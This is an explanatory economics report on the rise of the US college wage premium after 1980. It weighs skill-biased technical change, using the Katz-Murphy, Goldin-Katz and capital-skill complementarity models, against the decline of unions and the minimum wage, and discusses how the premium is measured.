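# Why the US college wage premium rose after 1980: skill-biased technical change and labour institutions

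## What the college premium measures and how it has moved since the 1960s

The college wage premium is the gap in pay between workers with a college degree and workers with only a high-school diploma. In the United States it fell during the 1970s, rose steeply through the 1980s and 1990s, and has moved much less since. By the measure in McKay's *What happened to the college wage premium?* (2025), college graduates earned about 39 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000.

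Economists explain the rise in two main ways. The first, skill-biased technical change, is that new production methods, above all computers, raised the demand for skilled workers faster than colleges increased the supply. The second is that labour institutions (unions, labour law, the minimum wage and norms about fair pay) had held pay differences down, and lost much of their force after about 1980. A variant of the second explanation links the premium to rising profits and workers' weaker bargaining power. The two sides have argued since the early 1990s, partly because they often have different pay gaps in mind.

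### How economists build the premium

Most of the figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It yields two wage series. For the first, interviewers use an annual supplement, traditionally in March, to ask about total earnings, weeks worked and usual hours in the previous calendar year. Dividing earnings by weeks gives weekly pay, and this series goes back to the early 1960s. For the second, interviewers ask a quarter of the sample each month what they earn now, and workers paid by the hour give their hourly rate. Comparable monthly data start in 1973. Acemoglu and Autor (2010), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, judge the monthly data more accurate for hourly wages, because people recall last year's hours badly and the annual supplement lacks usual weekly hours before 1976.

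The next choice is whom to compare. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, take full-time employees aged 25 to 64 and keep only those whose schooling stopped at exactly a high-school diploma or exactly a college degree. For each year they then fit an equation of the form

ln(weekly pay) = a + b × college + c × age + d × nonwhite + error,

where "college" is 1 for a graduate and 0 otherwise. The coefficient b is the premium, the average gap between graduates and high-school workers once age and race are held constant. The controls matter less than one might expect. In 2023 the raw gap was 75 per cent and the adjusted one 71 per cent.

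To measure the college premium, Acemoglu and Autor sort workers into 40 groups by sex, schooling and years of potential experience, calculate each group's average pay every year, and combine the averages using fixed weights. Without fixed weights, the premium could change just because graduates became younger on average or more of them were women, even if pay within every group stayed the same.

Because b is a difference between logarithms, economists quote it in log points, which are hundredths of a natural log unit. Log points are close to percentages only when the gap is small. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín put the premium at 0.626 in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, in an abstract that appears in *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Raising e to the power 0.626 gives 1.87, so graduates earned 87 per cent more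 in 2022, and the same calculation gives 78 per cent for 2026. The drop is therefore 5.1 log points or nine percentage points, and a reader who mixes the two scales will think that studies disagree when they do not.

None of these numbers measures how much a particular person would gain from going to college. Graduates differ from other workers in ways that no survey records, and the premium leaves out tuition, which has kept rising, as well as health insurance and other benefits.

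### From the 1960s to the plateau

Bengali and colleagues' raw figures show that graduates earned about 47 per cent more than high-school workers in 1961. The premium fell between 1971 and 1978, and the hourly data also show this decline. Lemieux (2010), in *What Do We Really Know about Changes in Wage Inequality?*, finds a gap of 37 log points for both men and women around 1974 and 32 around 1979. The premium had also shrunk sharply in the 1940s. Over the very long run, the rise since 1980 looks more like a recovery, because the series in Autor, Goldin and Katz's *Online Appendix to Extending the Race between Education and Technology* is only about four log points higher in 2017 than in 1914.

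Researchers agree that the college premium rose after 1979. Autor and colleagues find that it grew by 1.19 log points a year from 1979 to 1999, or about 24 in all. McKay's series defines the premium differently but shows a similar rise, from 39 to 79 per cent between 1980 and 2000, or 25 log points. Lemieux's hourly gap for men rose a little less, from 32 to 53 log points, with about two thirds of the increase in the first ten years. The timing will matter later in this report, since a steady cause would produce a different pattern from one concentrated in the early 1980s.

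The college premium can rise because graduates earn more or because other workers earn less, and for men it rose largely for the second reason. Acemoglu and Autor find that the real earnings of men with only a high-school diploma fell by 12 log points between 1979 and 1992. Men with exactly a four-year degree gained only 13 log points from 1979 to 2008, less than they had gained in the ten years after 1963. Among women, both groups gained from the 1980s on, and graduates gained faster until about 2000.

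Since 2000 the premium has been high and nearly flat. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank close to the labour movement, publishes annual estimates of the hourly wage premium, controlling for age, sex and other traits. In EPI's *The college wage premium has stagnated in recent years*, the premium rises from 0.488 in 2000 to a peak of 0.528 in 2016, then falls to 0.510 in 2023. The net gain over those 23 years was two log points, compared with four in the seven years before 2000. The flattening is not specific to the CPS. In *Has the College Wage Premium Continued to Rise?*, Ashworth and Ransom (2019) followed successive birth cohorts through five large household surveys and found it in every survey, from the cohorts born around 1970 onward.

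The start date of the plateau depends on who counts as a graduate. Acemoglu and Autor, whose college group includes people with postgraduate degrees, saw no plateau when they wrote in 2010. Their premium reached a record 68 log points, or 97 per cent, in 2008. Pay for postgraduates had kept climbing, while pay growth had slowed for people who stopped at a bachelor's degree. Autor and colleagues estimate that the return to each year of college rose from 12.6 log points in 2000 to 14.1 in 2017, while the return to each year of postgraduate study rose from 13.1 to 17.6.

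### Why recent figures disagree

The table sets side by side the latest figure from several series. They run from 67 to 97 per cent.

| Series | How it is built | Premium |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Autor | Weekly pay, annual supplement; postgraduates included; fixed mix of workers | 97% (2008) |
| Azar and co-authors, in Marginal Revolution | Monthly survey | 78% (2026) |
| Bengali and colleagues | Weekly pay, annual supplement; exactly college against exactly high school; age and race controls | 71% (2023) |
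| EPI | Hourly pay; controls for age, sex and other traits | 67% (2023) |

The simplest method, a ratio of medians with no controls, gives an even lower figure. *25 years of flat wages and no increase in the college wage* (2026), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post based on official data, gives inflation-adjusted median weekly pay in 2025 as $1,580 for workers with a bachelor's degree and $980 for high-school graduates, a gap of 61 per cent. In 2000 the gap was 64 per cent. These figures are low partly because medians don't reflect how far the best-paid graduates have pulled ahead.

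Weekly and hourly gaps also differ, because weekly pay depends on hours worked. If full-time graduates work longer weeks than full-time high-school workers, the weekly gap will be larger. Lemieux prefers hourly pay because supply and demand affect the price of an hour of work. The level of Azar and co-authors' series probably has another explanation. They carry it back to 1914, as Autor and colleagues do, and if they also adopted the older series' treatment of postgraduates, that would explain much of the difference between their series and EPI's.

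Differences in level between estimates of the premium mostly matter little, but after 2020 the estimates also disagree about its direction. Bengali and colleagues find that the premium edged up between the pandemic and 2023, whereas David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew, using hourly pay from the monthly survey, found faster wage gains for less educated workers in the same years. Bengali and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because they infer weekly pay from a whole year's earnings and use different controls. Their data end in 2023, too early to check the fall to 2026 in the monthly data.

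Two defects in the survey make the premium harder to measure. The first is non-response to the monthly earnings question, which rose from roughly 16 per cent of workers in 1979 to about 35 per cent by 2006. The Census Bureau fills the blanks with the wage of a similar respondent. Some researchers drop these cases and others keep them, but Lemieux tried both and found that the choice had little effect on the trends. The second is top-coding, the practice of capping very high earnings in the public files to protect respondents' privacy, which mainly affects graduates. The Census Bureau changed its top-coding rules in April 2023. The change can inflate the measured premium, so uncorrected data would tend to hide part of a fall after 2022. *Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) addressed this by applying one cap to all the monthly data from 2018 to June 2026. This changed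 the estimated fall in the return to a year of schooling in occupations exposed to AI, relative to other occupations, only from 0.55 to 0.53 log points.

### The premium is only part of wage inequality

The premium compares two averages. It is silent about the spread of pay among graduates, or among high-school workers, and that spread is large. In Lemieux's data for men, differences between workers with the same schooling and experience made up about 59 per cent of the variance of log hourly wages around 2005. To describe the whole distribution economists use percentile gaps. The 90/50 gap is the distance between the worker at the 90th percentile and the median worker, and the 50/10 gap is the distance between the median worker and the one at the 10th percentile. Lemieux's figures, in log points of hourly pay and adjusted for changes in the mix of workers, show how differently these have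 behaved:

| Around | Premium, men | 90/50, men | 50/10, men | Premium, women | 90/50, women | 50/10, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 37 | 61 | 70 | 37 | 57 | 50 |
| 1979 | 32 | 59 | 70 | 32 | 59 | 47 |
| 1989 | 46 | 72 | 73 | 46 | 68 | 63 |
| 1999 | 53 | 80 | 67 | 54 | 77 | 55 |
| 2005 | 55 | 84 | 66 | 56 | 78 | 56 |

In the 1980s the college premium rose and wage gaps widened in both halves of the distribution. Afterwards the upper half kept widening while the lower half narrowed, and for men the gap between the 50th and 10th percentiles (the 50/10 gap) ended below its 1974 level. Between 1989 and 2005 men's college premium rose by nine log points while their 50/10 gap fell by seven. Autor and colleagues find that the 90/10 gap grew by another 12 log points between 2000 and 2017, while their measure of the college premium rose by only about four.

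Acemoglu and Autor confine their analysis to the 5th through 95th percentiles of earnings, because high earners often refuse to answer surveys or understate their pay, and top-coding caps the highest reported earnings. Researchers studying the top 1 per cent use tax records instead. No version of the premium includes profits or capital gains, because they are not wages.

The two literatures often study different measures of inequality. Economists who study supply and demand usually try to explain the college premium. Those who study the minimum wage tend to look at the 50/10 gap, where a wage floor acts most directly, and those who study unions often look at the variance of men's wages. This difference confused a debate in the 2000s about when inequality grew. *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, by Autor, Katz and Kearney, uses the term "revisionist" for the view that the growth of inequality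 was an episode of the early 1980s, driven largely by a falling real minimum wage. It argues that slower growth in overall inequality during the 1990s hid diverging trends within it. Lemieux concluded that both sides had their facts right, since broad measures rose mainly in the 1980s while inequality in the upper half rose throughout. So even if a lower minimum wage were shown to have widened the 50/10 gap, the college premium would still need explaining, and a good model of the premium might explain little about the pay of the bottom tenth.

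### Union density and the minimum wage

Union density, the share of wage and salary workers who belong to a union, peaked at almost 35 per cent in 1954. Membership kept growing until 1979, when it reached about 21 million. Density was 20.1 per cent in 1983, the first year of the present survey series, and 10.0 per cent in 2025. Older figures are not strictly comparable with newer ones, but if they are taken at face value, about 15 of the 25 percentage points lost since the peak had been lost by 1983, when the college premium had only just begun to rise.

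The fall in union density came from the private sector. In the 1940s, about a third of private non-farm workers belonged to unions, compared with a tenth of public employees. The private share was about 17 per cent by 1983 and 5.9 per cent, or 7.4 million people, in 2025, according to *Six facts about union density in the United States* (Bauer and Cole, 2026). They add that the private decline has slowed since around 2010. Public-sector density rose fast after 1960 and was 32.9 per cent in 2025. Bauer and Cole's public figure of 34.3 per cent covers only state and local workers.

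Some sources instead count coverage, which also includes non-members paid under a union contract. EPI's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025* puts coverage at 11.2 per cent overall, 6.8 per cent in the private sector and 36.4 per cent in the public sector. Coverage is the better guide to effects on pay because a contract applies to members and non-members alike. All the 2025 figures use eleven months of data because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.

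Congress sets the federal minimum wage in dollars and does not index it to prices, so its real value rises when Congress raises the rate and falls between increases. In 2023 dollars, adjusted with the consumer price index, the minimum was worth about $14.00 an hour in 1968 and $12.20 in 1979. Congress left the rate at $3.35 from 1981 until 1990, and by 1989 inflation had reduced its real value to about $8.20, roughly a third less than in 1979. Later increases raised the real value to about $10.30 in 2009, when the current rate of $7.25 took effect. That rate was still in force in 2025, though many states had by then set much higher minimums. EPI puts the average minimum at $13.70 in states with high union density and $9.30 in states with low density.

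## The technology account: demand for graduates growing faster than supply

*Long-Run Changes in the U.S. Wage Structure* (Goldin and Katz, 2007) estimates that the US college wage premium rose from 31 log points in 1950 to 62 in 2005. Over the same period, the share of paid work done by college graduates, counted in full-time jobs, rose from about 8 per cent to about 32 per cent, an increase in supply that would usually lower the premium.

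In 1970, a decade before the post-1980 rise in the premium, the American economist Finis Welch asked why rates of return had "failed to decline" after decades of rising education. He reasoned that demand for educated workers must have grown fast enough to absorb the new supply. In the mid-1970s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this process as a race between technology, which keeps raising demand for educated workers, and schools, which keep raising their number. The pay gap depends on whether demand or supply grows faster.

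Acemoglu (2000), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and The Labor Market*, distinguishes two explanations for why the college premium rose after 1980. The steady-demand hypothesis is that technology raised the demand for skill at about the same pace before and after 1980, and the premium rose because the supply of graduates grew more slowly. The acceleration hypothesis, which Acemoglu thinks more likely, is that computers raised demand faster than earlier technology had. Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, made the first full case for steady demand, and Goldin and Katz extended it to most of the twentieth century. All of them use the same small model.

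### From a production function to the premium

Suppose the whole economy makes one product, Q, from S hours of college labour and U hours of high-school labour. The canonical model links them with this formula:

Q = [α(aS)^ρ + (1 − α)(bU)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a and b are the productivity of an hour of each kind of labour, and α is the share of work activities that employers give to college labour. The parameter ρ, which must be below 1, sets how easily one kind of labour can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 1.4 and graduates become 10 per cent more expensive relative to high-school workers, employers cut their relative use of graduates by about 14 per cent. Economists call the formula "constant elasticity of substitution", or CES, because σ is the same whatever the mix of workers.

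Next comes an assumption about pay. Competing employers hire each kind of labour until the last hour adds to output exactly what it costs, so each wage equals a marginal product, the derivative of Q with respect to that kind of labour:

college wage = Q^(1−ρ) × α × a^ρ × S^(ρ−1)

high-school wage = Q^(1−ρ) × (1 − α) × b^ρ × U^(ρ−1)

Dividing one by the other removes Q, so growth that raises both wages equally has no effect on the ratio:

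college wage / high-school wage = [α/(1 − α)] × (a/b)^ρ × (S/U)^(ρ−1)

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, gives the equation on which the whole account rests:

ln(college wage / high-school wage) = (1/σ) × [D − ln(S/U)]

where D = σ ln[α/(1 − α)] + (σ − 1) ln(a/b).

The left-hand side is the log of the college premium, and S/U is the relative supply of college labour. D, which economists call relative demand, covers everything else that affects the premium. It is in the same units as the log of relative supply, so if both grow by 4 per cent a year, the premium does not change. If supply growth then drops to 2 per cent, the premium rises by 2/σ log points a year. A larger σ means employers can more easily substitute one kind of worker for the other, so the premium is less sensitive to supply.

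In this model, skill-biased technical change is any technological change that raises D. A rise in α, which moves work activities from high-school to college labour, always raises D. A rise in graduates' relative productivity, a/b, raises D only if σ is greater than 1. If σ is below 1, employers need so many fewer hours from the more productive graduates that relative demand falls. Goldin and Katz report that published estimates of σ range from 1 to 2.5, so economists usually treat a rise in a/b as biased towards skill.

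This model has no unions, minimum wage or bargaining. Katz and Murphy make a slightly weaker assumption than perfect competition, which is that observed pay and employment lie on employers' demand curve. A wage floor can meet that condition if employers respond by hiring fewer of the workers it covers. Pay that includes a share of the employer's profits violates it, because such pay exceeds the worker's marginal product.

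### What Katz and Murphy found

Katz and Murphy used CPS annual supplement data on the pay and employment of about 1.4 million workers from 1963 to 1987. They sorted these workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and years of experience. To measure pay, they used only full-time workers with a strong attachment to the labour force, since they wanted the price of a stable kind of labour. To measure supply, they counted the hours of everyone who had worked at least one week in the year.

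The table gives their figures for three eight-year periods, in log points. Graduates' share of labour is their share of all hours, with each group's hours weighted by its average relative pay.

| Period | Growth in graduates' share of labour | Change in graduates' pay relative to high-school graduates |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–71 | 17.8 | +8.8 |
| 1971–79 | 24.1 | −11.5 |
| 1979–87 | 15.6 | +11.7 |

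The supply of graduates grew fastest in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and slowest in the 1980s, when the premium rose most. But supply grew in every period, and graduates' relative pay was still higher at the end than at the beginning, so supply growth alone cannot explain the data.

Katz and Murphy tested this more formally. If employers' demand had not changed, the groups of workers that became more plentiful should have lost pay. Multiplying each group's change in pay by its change in quantity, then adding up the results, should therefore give a negative number. They calculated this sum for 64 groups, comparing every pair of five five-year periods. Five of the six comparisons between the mid-1960s and about 1980 were negative, which mostly fits stable demand, but all four that involved the mid-1980s were positive. When they removed a steady trend from each group's pay and quantity,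 as if demand had grown at a constant rate, eight of the ten comparisons were negative. One of the two exceptions was the change from around 1980 to around 1985, and Katz and Murphy conceded that demand for women and for more educated workers had probably grown somewhat faster in that decade.

To estimate the canonical equation they had to turn everyone into one of two kinds of labour. They treated high-school graduates and college graduates as pure types and let the data place the rest, by checking whose pay each intermediate group's pay had followed. A person with some college counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate. A high-school dropout counted as 0.93 of a high-school graduate, with a small negative amount of college labour. They could not observe D, so they replaced it with a straight line in time. The result was

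log premium = constant − 0.709 × log relative supply + 0.033 × year

with standard errors of 0.150 and 0.007. The implied elasticity of substitution is 1/0.709, or 1.41, and the equation accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in the premium.

If the relative supply of graduates grows by 5 per cent a year, these estimates imply that supply lowers the premium by 0.709 × 5, or about 3.5 log points a year. The trend raises it by 3.3, so the premium falls by about 0.2 log points a year, which is almost flat. If supply growth drops to 2.5 per cent, supply lowers the premium by only 1.8 log points a year, and the premium rises by 1.5 a year, or 15 in a decade, with no change in the technology trend. The premium stays constant when supply grows by 3.3/0.709, or about 4.7 per cent a year. Actual supply growth averaged 4.5 per cent over the 25 years, and the premium had almost no trend over the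 period as a whole.

Katz and Murphy found that the college premium moved within generations much as it moved overall, and concluded that the price of college skills had changed. If college graduates had instead become more able relative to high-school graduates between the 1970s and the 1980s, the premium could have risen without any change in demand. But it should then have stayed roughly constant within each generation, because people's schooling and talents change little after their twenties.

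To find the source of the demand, Katz and Murphy divided the economy into 150 combinations of industry and occupation and measured how far employment had shifted towards those that used many graduates. Such shifts, for instance from factory work to professional and business services, explained about a third of the growth in demand that their model required. Imports explained little, even in the 1980s, when the trade deficit was large. The rest of the growth happened within the 150 combinations. Graduates' share of employment rose in almost every industry even as they became more expensive, and Katz and Murphy thought the likely reason was skill-biased technical change, including the spread of computers.

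### Why the supply of graduates slowed

Goldin and Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology* (2008) applies the same equation to the years from 1915 to 2005. At their preferred elasticity of 1.64, a 10 per cent rise in relative supply lowers the premium by 6.1 per cent. On that basis, supply and demand each grew by about 2.9 per cent a year over the 90 years, and the premium was about the same in 2005 as in 1915. Supply grew faster than demand until 1980 and more slowly afterwards.

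Most of the evidence for steady demand growth comes from comparing the periods before and after 1980. Between 1960 and 1980 relative supply grew by 3.89 per cent a year and the premium did not rise. Between 1980 and 2005 supply grew by only 2.26 per cent a year and the premium rose by 0.90 log points a year. The equation puts demand growth after 1980 at 1.64 × 0.90 + 2.26, or about 3.7 per cent a year. Before 1980, when the premium was flat, demand grew at the same rate as supply, about 3.9 per cent a year. Demand therefore grew no faster after 1980, and if supply had kept growing at its earlier rate, the premium would have fallen slightly.

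Immigration accounts for little of the slowdown in supply. Annual supply growth fell by 1.62 percentage points between the two periods, of which Goldin and Katz attribute 1.40 to workers born in the United States and 0.22 to immigrants. About 0.97 of the 1.40 came from slower gains in schooling between one generation and the next, and the rest from the changing size of generations. Dividing 0.97 by the elasticity of 1.64 gives 0.59, so slower gains in schooling among native-born Americans account for 0.59 of the 0.90 log points by which the premium rose each year.

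Americans born in 1900 averaged 8.5 years of schooling, and those born in 1950 averaged 13.2. People born in 1975 had only 0.7 years more than those born in 1950. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, extends the series to people born in 1993, who averaged 14.4 years, and finds that schooling has risen about a third as much per decade of birth since 1951 as it did before. This slowdown affects the workforce gradually because each generation works for some 40 years. Relative supply grows when the people starting work have more schooling than those retiring. The well-schooled generations born before 1950 kept raising the average as they replaced older workers, and later generations added much less.

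It is less certain why schooling stopped rising so fast. In MIT lecture notes, Autor (2015) places the break in the early 1970s, especially for men, and lists the explanations that the economists David Card and Thomas Lemieux had examined. These include higher college costs and lower returns to a degree. The premium was falling in the 1970s, so school-leavers who looked at graduates' pay had less reason to enrol. Students could also defer the draft during the Vietnam War, which probably pushed male enrolment above its normal level in the late 1960s and let it fall back when conscription ended. Card and Lemieux also considered the size of the baby-boom generations and the end of a long improvement in students' family backgrounds.

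If low returns helped to cause the slowdown, a glut of graduates lowers the premium at first but raises it years later, because fewer young people go to college. By the same logic, the high premium of the 1980s and 1990s should have drawn many more people into college, but gains in schooling since then have been modest. Katz notes that much of the growth in college places after 1980 came in community colleges, for-profit colleges and less selective public institutions with fewer resources.

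### A test across age groups

A single national series is a weak test of any theory. Katz and Murphy had 25 annual observations, each closely related to the one before, and said they were somewhat sceptical of an elasticity estimated from them. In 2001, Card and Lemieux ran a stronger test by comparing age groups in the United States, Britain and Canada.

The canonical equation treats a graduate aged 28 and a graduate aged 55 as the same kind of labour. Card and Lemieux assumed that employers can replace one with the other only imperfectly. If σE is the elasticity between college and high-school labour, and σA the elasticity between age groups with the same schooling, the log premium for age group j becomes, apart from a constant for each group,

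log premium of group j = (1/σE) × [D − ln(S/U)] − (1/σA) × [ln(Sj/Uj) − ln(S/U)]

The first part is the old equation and is the same for every age group. The second depends on whether graduates are scarcer in this age group than in the whole workforce. With an illustrative σA of 5, if relative supply among the young falls 20 log points behind relative supply overall, the premium among the young will be 4 log points higher than the first part alone implies.

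Growth in schooling slowed, starting with people born in the early 1950s, who reached their late twenties around 1980. If this slowdown raised the college premium, the premium should have risen first and most among the young, and the wide gap should have followed those generations as they aged. A general rise in demand would not by itself produce this pattern. Card and Lemieux found that the premium did rise among younger men relative to older men, and that the slowdown began with the same generations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. In Katz and Murphy's US data, between 1979 and 1987, male college graduates in their first five years of work gained about 31 log points relative to high-school graduates with the same experience. Among men with 26 to 35 years of experience, the gain was under five log points.

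A change that affected all ages alike, such as a new technology or pay norm, could not produce that pattern. Still, young people without degrees may be the first to suffer when factories stop hiring or the minimum wage loses value, since seniority rules protect older workers. Katz and Murphy suspected something similar, because the supply of young workers did not explain why older high-school men pulled so far ahead of younger ones in the 1980s. The test supports the claim that the supply of graduates affects their pay, which is the part of the account that opponents have least reason to dispute, but it does not show what D represents.

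### How much inequality runs through schooling

In 2020 Autor, Goldin and Katz applied the same analysis to their long premium series. No survey recorded schooling in the nineteenth century, so Katz uses the pay of clerks relative to production workers instead, which extends the record back to 1825. That gap widened as factories and larger firms needed more people who could keep accounts and write letters, while few Americans could attend high school. It narrowed after about 1910, when towns built many public high schools. The growth of demand relative to supply therefore accounts for falling pay gaps as well as rising ones.

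To find how much of the rise in inequality is due to schooling, Goldin and Katz estimated what each year of education added to hourly pay in 1980 and in 2005. A year of college added 7.6 log points in 1980 and 12.9 in 2005, while a year of postgraduate study added 7.3 and 14.2. They then recalculated every worker's 1980 wage using the 2005 returns and every worker's 2005 wage using the 1980 returns, and averaged the two results. Higher returns to schooling explained 65 per cent of the growth in the variance of log wages and about 55 per cent of the growth in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. They explained 62 per cent of the growth in variance among men and 37 per cent among women.

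Updating Autor, Goldin and Katz, Katz finds that rising returns to schooling explain 75 per cent of the growth in wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33 per cent from 2000 to 2023. Differences in pay among graduates, including the very highest earners, matter more in the later period. The 75 and 33 per cent figures measure how much of the growth in inequality came from higher returns to schooling, whatever raised those returns. They would be the same if weaker unions had caused the entire rise in the premium.

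### Demand as what is left over

The main objection to the technology account is that economists do not directly observe D, the relative demand for graduates. Katz and Murphy assumed that it followed a linear trend, while Goldin and Katz chose an elasticity and calculated the D that would make the equation hold. Both methods count anything other than supply that moved the premium as demand, so attributing it to technology is an inference. Acemoglu, who believes that technology is the main cause, concedes that economists have no direct measure of how far a technology favours skill.

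Demand measured as a residual also includes the effects of institutions. Goldin and Katz's method implies that relative demand for graduates fell during the 1940s, which they attribute to wartime wage controls and the surge in union membership. They also say that the fast growth of measured demand in the 1980s may partly reflect the falling minimum wage and the decline of unions. Katz and Murphy's equation fits worst from the late 1970s to the early 1980s, when the premium began to rise.

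The choice of elasticity also decides how the account divides the credit between supply and demand. The figures for 1960–80 imply demand growth of 3.9 per cent a year whatever σ is, because the premium was flat. For 1980–2005 the answer depends on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Implied growth of demand, 1980–2005 (per cent a year) | Compared with 1960–80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.2 | slower |
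| 1.64 | 3.7 | about the same |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | faster |

All three elasticities lie within the published range. An elasticity of 2.5 implies that demand for graduates accelerated in the computer era, whereas Goldin and Katz find no such acceleration in the same data. The result also depends on the base period. In the slides for his 2025 talk, Katz compares the years after 1980 with 1939–79 and attributes three quarters of the change to slower supply and one quarter to faster demand. The base period now includes the 1940s, when wage controls and unions pushed measured demand down, which probably explains some of the apparent acceleration in demand.

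Another difficulty is that demand may depend on supply. Acemoglu argues that firms develop the machines they can sell, and that more graduates create a larger market for machines that graduates use. On this view, the surge of graduates in the 1970s helped cause the growth in demand that followed. This would explain the timing better than a coincidental computer revolution. It would also mean that the trend in Katz and Murphy's equation is not independent of supply, so the supply coefficient of −0.709 combines the immediate effect of more graduates on their pay with part of the later response of demand.

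Defenders of the account reply that employers in almost every industry hired more graduates relative to high-school workers even as graduates' relative pay rose. If weaker unions and a lower minimum wage had merely made high-school workers cheaper, employers should have shifted towards them instead. According to Katz's slides, the same shift towards graduates occurred within individual plants, and it went furthest where firms had invested most in computers, research and new equipment. This evidence about technology does not depend on the fitted trend.

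The joint rise in graduates' relative pay and share of employment is strong evidence that demand for them grew over the period as a whole. The number of graduates grew so much between 1963 and 1987 that, with constant demand, their relative pay should have fallen a long way, and no plausible change in unions or the minimum wage was large enough to hide that fall. The evidence is weaker for any single decade. The number of graduates looking for work depended largely on schooling, so their share of employment would have risen in the 1980s whatever happened to demand in that decade. The joint rise therefore cannot show how much of the premium's increase in the 1980s and 1990s was due to technology.

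The equation has also predicted poorly beyond the years Katz and Murphy used to fit it. Bowlus, Bozkurt and colleagues (2017), in *Wages and Employment*, attribute this failure to poor measures of the price and quantity of skill, not to the model.

The account also does not easily explain why men with only a high-school diploma lost real earnings after 1979. In the canonical model, inventions that make graduates more productive and growth in the number of graduates both raise total output and with it the marginal product of high-school labour, so both should have raised high-school pay. Acemoglu calls this a major shortcoming of purely technological explanations, and suspects that technology lowered these wages partly indirectly, by changing how firms organise work and by weakening unions. Within the model, only a rise in α can lower the high-school wage, because it shifts work activities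 from high-school labour to graduates.

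## How new technology raises the relative pay of skilled workers

In the canonical model, technology accounts for whatever part of the premium the supply of graduates cannot explain. Later work tries to replace that unexplained trend with something observable: the falling price of equipment, the tasks that machines take over from people, or the age of the technologies in use. Each can raise the college premium, but they affect the real pay of workers without a degree differently.

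### Cheaper equipment

In 2019 the US stock of equipment, including software and adjusted for quality, was more than eighty times its 1963 level. The stock of buildings and other structures was less than five times its 1963 level. Equipment grew so fast because it became cheaper. Its relative price fell by 4.3 per cent a year up to 1992 and by 6.6 per cent a year afterwards, according to Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021), in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*.

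In 1969 the economist Zvi Griliches found that capital in US manufacturing went together with skilled labour more than with unskilled labour. Krusell, Ohanian, Ríos-Rull and Violante (2000), in *Capital-Skill Complementarity and Inequality: A Macroeconomic Analysis*, built this property into a model of the whole economy. They wanted to know whether equipment could explain the premium with no hidden trend in favour of graduates. Their production function has four inputs:

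Y = A × B^c × [μU^m + (1 − μ)(λK^n + (1 − λ)S^n)^(m/n)]^((1 − c)/m)

Y is output, A is general productivity, B is structures, K is equipment, and U and S are hours of unskilled and skilled labour, adjusted for efficiency. The inner brackets combine equipment and skilled labour into a bundle, and the outer brackets combine that bundle with unskilled labour. μ and λ are weights, and c is the share of income that goes to structures. The exponents m and n determine how easily employers can swap one input for another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − m) between unskilled labour and the bundle, and 1/(1 − n) between equipment and skilled labour. Capital-skill complementarity means that m is larger than n, so equipment replaces unskilled workers more easily than skilled ones.

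If each wage equals a marginal product and the efficiency of an hour's work stays constant, the premium grows each year by

(1 − m) × (growth of U − growth of S) + (m − n) × θ × (growth of K − growth of S)

where θ is equipment's share of what the bundle earns. The first term is the familiar effect of relative supply. The second is new, and it is positive whenever m exceeds n and equipment grows faster than skilled hours. When sorting machines become cheap, for example, a parcel firm buys more of them and needs fewer sorters for each parcel, but it still needs engineers and planners to run them. Each engineer now works with more machinery, and is worth more to the firm relative to a sorter. The supply of graduates enters both terms. More graduates lower the premium directly and also leave each graduate with less equipment.

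Krusell and colleagues estimated m at 0.401 and n at −0.495 on data for 1963–92, which gives elasticities of 1.67 and 0.67. Suppose, for illustration, that skilled hours grow 3 per cent a year faster than unskilled hours, equipment grows 5 per cent a year faster than skilled hours, and θ is 0.4. The growing relative supply of skilled labour then lowers the premium by 1.8 log points a year and equipment raises it by the same amount, so the premium stays constant. If equipment instead grows 8 per cent a year faster than skilled hours, the premium rises by about 1.1 log points a year.

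They estimated the parameters by making the model match three features of the data as closely as possible: the labour share, the ratio of total skilled pay to total unskilled pay, and the condition that investors expect the same return from a dollar spent on structures as from a dollar spent on equipment. Both investments yield a year's extra output and leave the investor with a worn asset. Equipment loses about 15 per cent of its value to wear each year, compared with about 2.8 per cent for structures, and it will also be cheaper to replace next year. At the rate equipment prices have fallen since 1992, an investor who expects 6 per cent therefore needs about 9 cents a year of extra output from a dollar of structures and about 26 cents from a dollar of equipment. The condition limits how productive equipment can be in the model, but it assumes that both kinds of capital carry the same tax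 and no risk premium.

The model closely follows the premium over those 30 years, as it rises in the late 1960s, falls until about 1980 and then rises steeply. This fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio of total skilled to unskilled pay is the premium multiplied by the ratio of hours. The hours come from the data, so a model that matches the pay ratio will also come close to the premium.

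### What newer data changed

Ohanian and his new co-authors ran a harder test, using years to which the model had not been fitted. They kept the parameters estimated on data up to 1992, fed in the actual quantities of equipment and labour up to 2019, and compared the model's premium with the real one. The model tracked the rise until the early 2000s and the slower growth until the mid-2010s, but missed a pickup in the last few years. This is good evidence that the relation between equipment, hours and the premium continued to hold after the original sample ended. However, their premium compares graduates, including postgraduates, with everyone who lacks a degree, and it kept rising after the narrower college premium had flattened.

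The same exercise greatly overpredicted the labour share. The model predicted that workers' share of income would rise from an average of 69 per cent in the original period to about 78 per cent by 2019, but the actual share fell by around five percentage points. When equipment and skilled labour are hard to substitute, growth in equipment makes skilled workers relatively scarce and raises their share of output. With the original elasticities, the rapid growth of equipment after 1992 therefore produced a large rise in the predicted labour share.

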